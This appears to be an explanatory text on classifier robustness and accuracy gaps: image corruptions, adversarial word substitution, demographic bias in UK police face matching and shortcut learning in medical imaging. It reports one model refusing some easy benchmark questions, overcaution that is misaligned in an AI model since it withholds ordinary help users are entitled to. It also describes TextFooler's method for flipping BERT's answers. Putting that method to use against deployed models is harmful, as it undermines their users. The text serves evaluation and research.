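Shifman and Weiss also found a way to reduce the problem without retraining the network. Their program scores every possible crop of the picture with a fixed formula and sends only the highest-scoring crop to the network. Two copies that differ by a one-pixel shift contain almost the same crops, so the same crop usually scores highest in both and the network receives identical input. With DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift then changed only about 1.3% of labels, and accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. The more stable labels are not necessarily correct, because if the network misclassifies the chosen crop, it also misclassifies every near-copy that produces the same crop.

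### Blur, noise and weather

Pictures also get damaged in ways that people notice but can easily see past. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test called ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, including motion blur, snow, fog and pixelation, each at five levels of severity. Developers may not train on these corruptions before taking the test. For a corruption *c*, the network's score is its error rate *E* summed over the five levels *s*, relative to that of AlexNet:

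$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

On clean photographs, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% and AlexNet 43.5%, so the newer network made 55% as many errors. On corrupted photographs it made 77% as many, averaged over the 15 kinds of corruption. ResNet-50 did better on these because it started with fewer errors. Corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's, so years of progress on the benchmark had done almost nothing to limit this increase.

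Accuracy on clean images also doesn't reliably predict which of several similar networks will do best on corrupted ones. DenseNet-121 misclassified 25.6% of clean images, more than ResNet-50, but made fewer errors on corrupted images (73% of AlexNet's). ResNeXt-50 was only one percentage point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, yet its errors on corrupted images were 68% of AlexNet's. Larger versions of these designs did even better on corrupted images.

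A second test used short sequences in which a picture changed slightly from frame to frame. When the picture slowly changed size, ResNet-18's answer changed between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time.

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that estimates of robustness from such a test vary a lot with which corruptions it includes. It says two corruptions overlap if networks that withstand one also tend to withstand the other. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, for example, no network's scores on Gaussian noise and shot noise differ by more than two points, so the average over their 15 corruptions counts nearly the same weakness twice.

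No list can cover every scene a camera might capture. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) describes a photograph he took with his phone of an apple in a mesh bag. His family could tell it was fruit, and their top guess was an apple. A leading image-recognition system gave it only one tag, "material".

### Replacing words with synonyms

A sentence has no pixels to nudge, so researchers test text classifiers by exchanging words. The best-known method is TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It needs only the classifier's confidence scores. The program first deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the current label *Y* falls:

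$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}),$$

where *X* is the text and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word *w*. If the deletion already flips the label, the program adds the new label's gain to the word's importance. It then skips words such as "the" and "when" and starts with the most important of the rest.

For that word, the program looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms in a table that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar words close together. It keeps those that are the same part of speech, puts each into the sentence, and uses a second network to discard any that change the sentence's meaning too much. If any remaining candidates flip the label, the program chooses the one among them that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise it chooses the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves to the next word.

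Jin and colleagues used the program TextFooler on BERT, a widely used language network that they had trained for several tasks. BERT's accuracy in telling positive Yelp reviews from negative ones fell from 97.0% to 6.6% when TextFooler replaced 13.9% of the words. The program queried the classifier an average of 827 times per review, so this was an attack rather than an ordinary rewording. In a control experiment on single sentences from film reviews, TextFooler replaced the same share of words as in the full attack but picked their positions at random. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. Even in the control, the program chose replacements that hurt the classifier, so an ordinary rewording that changed as many words would presumably lower accuracy less.

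*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) instead uses BERT to generate the replacements by predicting which words would fit a gap in the text. This helps the result read naturally, but a word that fits may not keep the original meaning. For example, both "wonderful" and "dreadful" fit the gap in "the acting was ___".

### When the test is at fault

If a replacement changes what the sentence means, a different answer may be correct. In one of its successful attacks, TextFooler replaced "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a positive film review with "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT classified the altered version as negative, as many people would.

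Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, checked how common such cases are by asking people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's sentences averaged 3.28 and those of an older method 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). A grammar checker found additional errors in half of TextFooler's altered texts. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a separate evaluation of several attacks, also found that the altered text was often unnatural and often no longer fit its original label.

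Morris and colleagues then raised the similarity thresholds until people on average agreed that the meaning was intact, added the grammar checker, and reran the search. The table gives BERT's accuracy under the original attack and the share of correctly classified texts for which each version of the attack found a change that flipped the answer. The last task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

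| Task | BERT's accuracy before and after TextFooler (Jin and colleagues) | Flips found with the original filters (Morris and colleagues) | Flips found with strict filters (Morris and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.0% → 11.5% | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Film reviews, full length | 90.9% → 13.6% | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0% → 6.6% | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 89.4% → 4.0% | 94.5% | 7.2% |

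On the Yelp reviews, the strict version of the attack would leave BERT with an accuracy of about 92% instead of 6.6%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the filters for meaning. Removing the grammar checker raised the attack's success rate only from 5.3% to 5.8%, while removing the threshold for similar words raised it to 74.6%.

A smaller but real problem remains. BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but called it positive when "film" became "films". A search can find a flip like this for roughly one text in ten.

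The strict figures may be too low for some purposes, because replacing a word can change a sentence's meaning without changing its verdict on the film. When Jin and colleagues had people label 100 film-review sentences and their altered versions, the labels agreed 92% of the time. That experiment attacked an older network than BERT, but it suggests that the strict filters also discard many real errors. Neither version tests whole-sentence paraphrases, so both may miss some failures.

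### Why no formula captures "similar to a person"

Both the image tests and the word tests need a rule for which changes should not affect the answer. Researchers have tried many ways to measure the distance between the original and changed inputs, but each measure differs from human judgment in some cases.

Goodfellow compared several ways of measuring the distance between images, using the handwritten digits of MNIST. By the usual straight-line distance, the closest pair of different digits was a 4 and a 9, which were 2.83 apart. A 4 and a noisy copy of it were 4.8 apart, so any limit loose enough to include the noisy copy would also let the 4 become a 9. The largest change to any single pixel works better here, because the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart by that measure and the noisy copy was 0.3 from its original. But this measure fails for shifts. If a sharp black-and-white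 edge moves by one pixel, some pixels change from 0 to 1, the largest change possible, even though nobody sees a difference.

For text, how much a change matters also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues point out that replacing "kid" with "girl" would hardly change whether a film review is positive or negative. But if the task is to decide what follows from "a kid with red hat is running", the same replacement turns the conclusion "a kid is running", which must be true, into "a girl is running", which might not be.

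Goodfellow would rather judge a classifier only by whether its answer is correct than use human perception as the standard, since people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. This definition is cleaner, but it requires someone to work out the correct answer for every altered input. That is slow and expensive, so researchers use distances instead and assume that an input close enough to a labelled one has the same label.

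### Tests that people write by hand

Another option is to have people write the variants and supply the answers. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner and colleagues start from a test example *x* and consider all inputs *x′* within a distance ε of it, together with their correct labels *y′*:

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}.$$

A contrast set is any sample from this collection, and a classifier passes only if it gets every member right. The definition still contains a distance *d*, but in practice the experts who write the examples use their own judgement instead. Unlike a synonym test, a contrast set can include small changes that should flip the answer, such as turning "a gripping film" into "a far from gripping film". It can also catch a classifier that is too stable and ignores a word that matters.

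Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, organised such tests into a method called CheckList, modelled on software testing. The tester draws up a table of language abilities, such as handling negation, against three types of test. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains the types. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples of one ability. An invariance test makes changes that should leave the answer alone, such as replacing one city's name with another in a hotel review. A directional expectation test makes changes that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "and the staff were rude" to a review shouldn't make the model rate it as more positive.

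A team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier found new bugs with CheckList, even though they had already tested the classifier extensively. In a second study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. CheckList is therefore useful for finding faults, but these results don't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how often real users write sentences like those in the tests, and testers can only check for weaknesses they think of.

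### Close variants in large general models

The same gap between single answers and consistent ones persists in the strongest general-purpose models, which can do far more than classify. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 families of easy questions, such as counting the objects in a picture. Each family consists of one original and three variants that change names, word order or layout but require the same skill. The models answered every question six times. If a model gets question *j* right $c_j$ times out of six, its consistency score for the family is

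$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4},$$

the probability that four answers drawn at random for each of the four questions are all right. The measure is severe: a single wrong answer among the 24 cuts a family's score to a third.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%, partly because it refused to answer some questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. These errors are more like those of an ordinary classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input.

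Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the family. When one of the top 12 models made any error in a family, it usually erred on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same one wrong. Of the 108 answers to that question, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined.

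Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so these rates don't apply to everyday questions. We also can't conclude that people would be more consistent, because nobody tested people on the variants. On the original questions, people working without tools were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models.

People and models struggled with different things. Kelly and colleagues selected their final set of questions from a wider pool, on which people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%). On the final set, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks. The final questions that all four human testers had solved were no easier for the models than those that one tester had missed.

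## How far can accuracy differ between groups of people?

A network can be much less accurate for some people than for others, even on unaltered pictures. One well-documented case is the face-matching software that British police use to search the Police National Database. Officers submit a photograph of an unknown suspect, often a still from CCTV, and the software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software.

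The full results are in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets to search a collection of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and White women and men. The collection also contained a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where anyone the software picked was the wrong person.

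When the right person was in the database, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. By that measure it is 99.9% accurate, with almost no difference between groups. But police also search for people who aren't in the database, and if the software always returns its best guess, it will pick the wrong person in every one of those searches. Users can prevent this by setting a threshold for the similarity score that the software gives each pair of faces.

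The table gives the share of true matches found at each threshold and then the false-positive rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned at least one stranger.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
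| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

### One threshold for everyone

Two photographs of the same person usually have a similarity score above 0.9, and photographs of different people usually score much lower, but the two ranges overlap. A high threshold therefore rejects some true matches, and a low one accepts some strangers. The overlap is larger for some groups than for others. The most similar stranger scored above 0.8 in about one in ten searches for Black women and in none of the searches for White men. The same threshold can therefore produce more false matches for one group than for another.

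The size of the gap depends on whether one measures it as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.8, Black women's false-positive rate was almost 100 times that of White women (9.9% against 0.1%), a difference of about 10 percentage points. At 0.7, the rate was about five times as high (71.6% against 14.9%), but the difference had grown to 57 points. Someone who saw only the ratios would conclude that lowering the threshold made the software fairer.

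False positives also become more likely as the database grows. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability *q* of exceeding the threshold, and the comparisons are independent, a search through *N* strangers returns at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^N.$$

The overall rate of 2.7% with 180,000 photographs implies that *q* is about 1 in 6.6 million. With 19 million photographs, the same *q* would give a false-positive rate of about 94%. This calculation is rough, because comparisons aren't really independent and the police database has a different mix of people. Still, the laboratory measured its rates on a collection about a hundredth the size of the police database.

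### The setting that police chose

The laboratory's draft findings reached the Home Office in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Wilding and Boffey report from internal documents, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, that police chiefs learned of the bias that September and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the police chiefs reversed the decision a month later.

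The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. But according to the Home Office's summary, searches at the police setting found over 99% of true matches. In the laboratory's results, searches found 97.4% of true matches at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8. If both sets of figures come from the same searches, the police were using a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

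It is hard to tell how many useful leads the higher threshold removed. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of the false positives and less than 2% of the true matches. On those figures, most of the lost leads would have been wrong. But the volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly well posed. Blurred CCTV stills probably give lower scores for true matches too, in which case a higher threshold would discard more real suspects. The documents Wilding and Boffey quote give the number of searches with potential matches, but that number doesn't show how many of the matches were right.

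The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check every match. This doesn't always prevent mistakes. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes how police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer, in January 2026 for a burglary more than 100 miles from his home and held him in a cell for 10 hours. The police force admitted that bias in the software may have played a part, but officers had also compared the photographs themselves. In another case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man they had arrested after he came 32nd in a list of suggested matches. Neither case shows how often such errors happen or whether a different threshold would have prevented them.

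In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that some investigators hadn't known a facial recognition match was only a lead and needed further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian coverage, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

### A newer version and a replacement

The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, released in 2020. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later upgrades had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The current version at the time was 5.9. NIST regularly tests face-matching software, and its results support part of Cognitec's claim. The false-match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% with the software Cognitec submitted in 2018 to 0.5% with the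 software it submitted in 2024. The police used neither of these versions, so the figures can't show how much an upgrade would have helped them.

The Home Office has instead bought software from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of this software on the same volunteers. Idemia's scores use a different scale, and at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 the software found every true match and returned no false positives. Outside this range, accuracy again differed between groups. At a threshold high enough to miss 5% of true matches overall, the software found 97.4% of true matches for Asian volunteers, 95.2% for White volunteers and 92.5% for Black volunteers. At a threshold low enough to produce 5% false positives, the only significant difference was between age groups.

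A perfect score is good evidence that the new software is better than the old, since both were tested on the same photographs. But a test this small could miss some errors. The volunteers included 60 Black women. If 5% of all Black women resembled some stranger closely enough to cause a false positive, a random sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance of including none of these women. The test also doesn't show that the same range of thresholds would work with poor photographs or a database of 19 million.

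### How many people a test includes

In group comparisons, the number of people often matters more than the number of pictures. If one photograph of a volunteer resembles a stranger, other photographs of that volunteer probably will too. If the 3,914 searches in the Cognitec test had been independent, the overall false-positive rate of 2.7% would have a standard error of 0.26 percentage points. The laboratory gives 0.5 points, about twice as large.

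For Black women at threshold 0.8, the standard error is 2.6 points, so a 95% confidence interval for their false-positive rate runs from roughly 5% to 15%. For White volunteers, the rate and its standard error are both 0.04%, as would be expected if a single volunteer had caused every false positive in the group. Any ratio that divides by this rate is therefore very uncertain, including the "almost 100 times" in news reports. There is little doubt that the gap exists, though. Even if the true rate for White people were five times the measured one, the rate for Black people would still be more than 25 times as high.

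Comparing many groups also makes it more likely that some gap will look significant by chance. The laboratory acknowledges this but decided it didn't need to correct for it. It made six main comparisons of false positives at 0.8, so a strict correction would divide the usual significance level of 0.05 by six, giving about 0.008. The overall difference between men and women (p = 0.025) would then no longer be significant, but the differences by ethnicity, by age, and between Black women and Black men still would be.

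The opposite mistake is to treat a gap that isn't statistically significant as if it were no gap. The laboratory's criteria class a system as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant, which is easier to achieve in a smaller test. At 0.85, the false-positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, a difference the laboratory considered too small to assess as significant. London's Metropolitan Police had cited an earlier test as evidence that its live face-matching system was free of bias. Pete Fussey, a researcher who has studied police use of the technology, replied that there wasn't enough data to support the claim.

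### Earlier audits of face software

The best-known early audit tested a simpler task, deciding whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Existing face datasets were unsuitable for comparing groups because up to 86% of the people in them had lighter skin. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by skin type, and ran commercial classifiers from three companies on them.

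| Company | Overall accuracy | Errors, darker-skinned women | Errors, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the companies had released new versions. Error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Large gaps can shrink within months when a company has a reason to work on them. But the follow-up used the same photographs as the first audit, so the three companies knew what kind of test to prepare for, and their improvement on other faces may have been smaller.

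*Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes a much larger study of face matching. NIST tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people, so small samples were much less of a problem. When the algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. The rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people, lowest for Eastern Europeans, and higher for women than for men. Rates of missed matches usually differed by less than a factor of three. The gaps varied greatly between algorithms, and some of the most accurate algorithms had small ones. NIST's results from September 2026 still show differences between groups, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

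### Speech, text and medical images

*Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017) checked captions for 80 speakers from five English-speaking regions. The captions were less accurate for women than for men, and least accurate for Scottish speakers. Later the same year, Tatman and Kasten tested YouTube's captions on different speakers, all American, and found no reliable difference between women and men, but did find differences by race and dialect. The first study had only 16 speakers per region, so a few unusually clear or noisy recordings could have changed its results substantially.

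In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on nearly 20 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The average rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers, and all five systems did worse on Black speakers.

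Groups of people differ in how they write. *Tagging Performance Correlates with Author Age* (Hovy and Søgaard, 2015) tested programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on. The programs had learned from old newspaper articles in English and German. They were more accurate on online reviews by people over 45 than on those by people under 35, and differences in vocabulary didn't fully explain the gap.

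*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) used census data and the location of each tweet to estimate which tweets were likely to contain African-American English. A common language-identification program classified 13.2% of these as not English, compared with 7.6% of tweets associated with White users. Researchers who use such a program to collect English tweets will lose a larger share of those written by Black people, which can affect their results.

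More recent studies have found accuracy gaps between groups in medical imaging. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested networks that read chest X-rays on five datasets from around the world. Compared with radiologists, the networks missed disease more often in groups such as women and Black patients, and more often still in Black women. Comparing a network's overall accuracy with that of experts can therefore be misleading, because the network can match them overall and still have larger gaps between groups than they do.

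In *Contrastive learning enhances fairness in pathology artificial intelligence systems* (2025), a team led by Kun-Hsing Yu at Harvard Medical School tested networks that diagnose cancer from tissue slides. Accuracy differed by race, sex or age in about 29% of the tasks, though this figure doesn't measure how large the gaps typically were. A modified training method removed most of the differences.

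### Why the gaps arise

Training lowers the average error over all examples. If a group makes up 2% of the training data, learning patterns that matter only for that group does little to lower that average. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets* by training networks on sets of chest X-rays with different shares of men and women. The networks did worse on whichever sex was missing or rare in training. The NIST study provides indirect evidence. Many algorithms developed in China did not have the high false-positive rates for East Asian faces that were common in algorithms developed elsewhere, probably because their developers had trained them on more East Asian faces.

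In the speech study, Koenecke and colleagues compared identical phrases spoken by Black and White speakers. The gap was just as large for these phrases, so differences in wording and grammar can't explain it. The systems must have been worse at processing the sound of Black speakers' speech, most likely because their training data included too few Black speakers.

Some inputs are harder regardless of how many examples the network has seen. Dense breast tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram, so a cancer in a dense breast may be barely visible. More training examples might narrow the gap in accuracy between dense and less dense breasts, but they can't add information that is missing from the image.

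Disease rates can also differ between groups. Suppose a test finds 90% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy people in each of two groups. If 20% of the first group has the disease, 69% of the positive results in that group are correct. If 2% of the second group has it, only 16% are. A network may also infer a patient's group from the image and use it to predict disease, since this improves its average accuracy. It will then tend to miss cases in the group where the disease is rare.

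Errors in the labels can distort both the training and the test. If a classifier's true accuracy is *a*, a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, then with two possible labels its measured accuracy is

$$a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e.$$

A classifier that is really 95% accurate in both groups would score 93.2% in a group where 2% of the labels are wrong, but only 86% in one where 10% are, so the test would show a gap that doesn't exist. The test can also miss a real gap. If doctors often overlook a disease in one group and the network learns to overlook it too, its wrong answers will match the wrong labels.

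A correctly recorded label can still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The program predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

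The National Physical Laboratory didn't investigate which of these factors caused Cognitec's gaps. In the table at the start of this section, the false-positive rate for Black men at 0.8 was only 0.4%, which rules out the simple explanation that the software had trouble with all photographs of Black people.

### Which error rate to compare

Which group a system works best for can depend on which type of error is measured. At a threshold of 0.9, the Cognitec software missed the fewest matches for Asian volunteers, finding 97.9% of their true matches, compared with 91.3% for White volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. But at a threshold of 0.8, it produced false positives far more often for Asian people than for White people.

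A missed match helps a suspect avoid identification, while a false positive can make a suspect of a stranger whose photograph is in the database. That stranger usually, but not always, belongs to the same group as the person police are looking for, so the groups police search for affect which groups face false positives. In the laboratory's test with equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked strangers. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest numbers, their share fell to 9%, and that of White men rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the software. Black women were still heavily overrepresented among the strangers after reweighting, because they account for only about 1% of those arrests, compared with 69% for White men.

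An error rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. The Metropolitan Police's live cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 10 of the cameras' 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false, which is about 0.5% of alerts but only 0.0003% of the faces scanned. Someone walking past a camera may care most about the smaller figure, while an officer deciding whether to stop the person in an alert needs the larger one.

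When groups differ in how common the condition is, no imperfect classifier can make every error rate equal. Chouldechova (2017) derived the reason in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, after a dispute over software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had objected that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were more often rated high-risk than White ones. The maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Let *p* be the share of a group that has the condition, PPV the share of positive results that are right, and FNR the share of real cases that the classifier misses. The false-positive rate, FPR, is then

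$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1 - p} \cdot \frac{1 - \text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1 - \text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, their false-positive rates must differ. In the medical example above, both groups had a false-positive rate of 10%. To make a positive result equally trustworthy in both while still finding 90% of cases, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8% in the group where the disease is rare. Developers could try to get closer to this by setting a separate threshold for each group, but then two patients with the same score could receive different answers because of their group.

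## Why do accurate networks rely on the wrong cues?

A network can also fail on pictures that share only an unusual background. It may label cows correctly in meadows but miss one on a beach, because grass predicted the label "cow" in its training photographs. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call such cues shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut predicts the label in the benchmark data but is incidental to the task, so it stops working when conditions change.

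"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three cues could separate these pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the positions no longer matched the shapes.

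Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so if a cue gives the right label for 95% of the pictures, learning anything else can help only with the remaining 5%. The cue also works for about 95% of a test set drawn at random from the same collection, so a network that relies on it scores well there too. Collecting more pictures in the same way doesn't change this.

When several cues predict the label, networks tend to rely on the simplest one, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. For example, a network may identify cows by the grass around them because grass is easier to detect than the shape of a cow. Some shortcuts are too faint for people to see, like the fragile patterns that may explain adversarial examples.

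### Birds on the wrong background

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or land. The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

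An ordinary ResNet50 network averaged 97.3% accuracy on new images, but only 60.0% on the group where it did worst (its worst-group accuracy). Kumar (2026) repeated the experiment in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* with similar results, and reports the accuracy for each group.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.7% |
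| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 93.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 57.3% |

The average is high because birds on the wrong background are rare. Kumar's network has an average accuracy, weighted by the shares in the table, of 97.0%. If it had mislabelled every waterbird on land, the average would still be above 96%. A program that looked only at the background would score 95%. On Kumar's test set, where half of each kind of bird is on the wrong background, the network scored about 86%.

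The network's accuracy on waterbirds was 36 percentage points lower when the background was land instead of water. It must also have used cues other than the background, because otherwise it would have mislabelled every bird on the wrong background. The drop in accuracy did not show up on the training set. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary network correctly labelled all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, apparently by memorising them instead of learning what waterbirds look like.

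### A pneumonia network that could recognise hospitals

In the best-known early case in medicine, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*). Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from these two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

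Pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%), so a network could predict pneumonia well by detecting where an X-ray came from. A network trained to identify the hospital system was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones.

The AUROC measures how often a network ranks a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it. In the combined data, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. So in about 73% of such pairs, the sick patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at the NIH, and knowing the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. In another 25%, both patients came from the same place, and a guess would be right half the time. Adding 73% to half of 25% gives an AUROC of about 0.86 for a program that uses only the hospital, and Zech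 and colleagues measured 0.861.

This also explains why the jointly trained network scored 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of its success on the mixed set came from comparisons between images from different hospitals.

To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each place. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one place as at the other, the network's score on its own test set rose, but its score in Indiana did not. The experiment with different rates is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the score of 0.815 is uncertain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885).

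A network can still rely on the wrong cues when it is used only in the hospital that supplied its training data. An earlier version of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), points out that a hospital may use some scanners mainly for intensive care and others for outpatients. The type of scanner then predicts disease even within that hospital.

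### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

By the autumn of 2020, several teams had reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the teams had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks. They used 408 positive X-rays that others had collected from scientific papers and websites, and negative ones from the NIH.

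The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on X-rays from other places, even though the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region. Simpler networks had the same problem.

The researchers then found that the networks responded to the markers that radiographers place on an X-ray to show left and right. The style of these markers differed between the sources. Swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the picture also raised the odds, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

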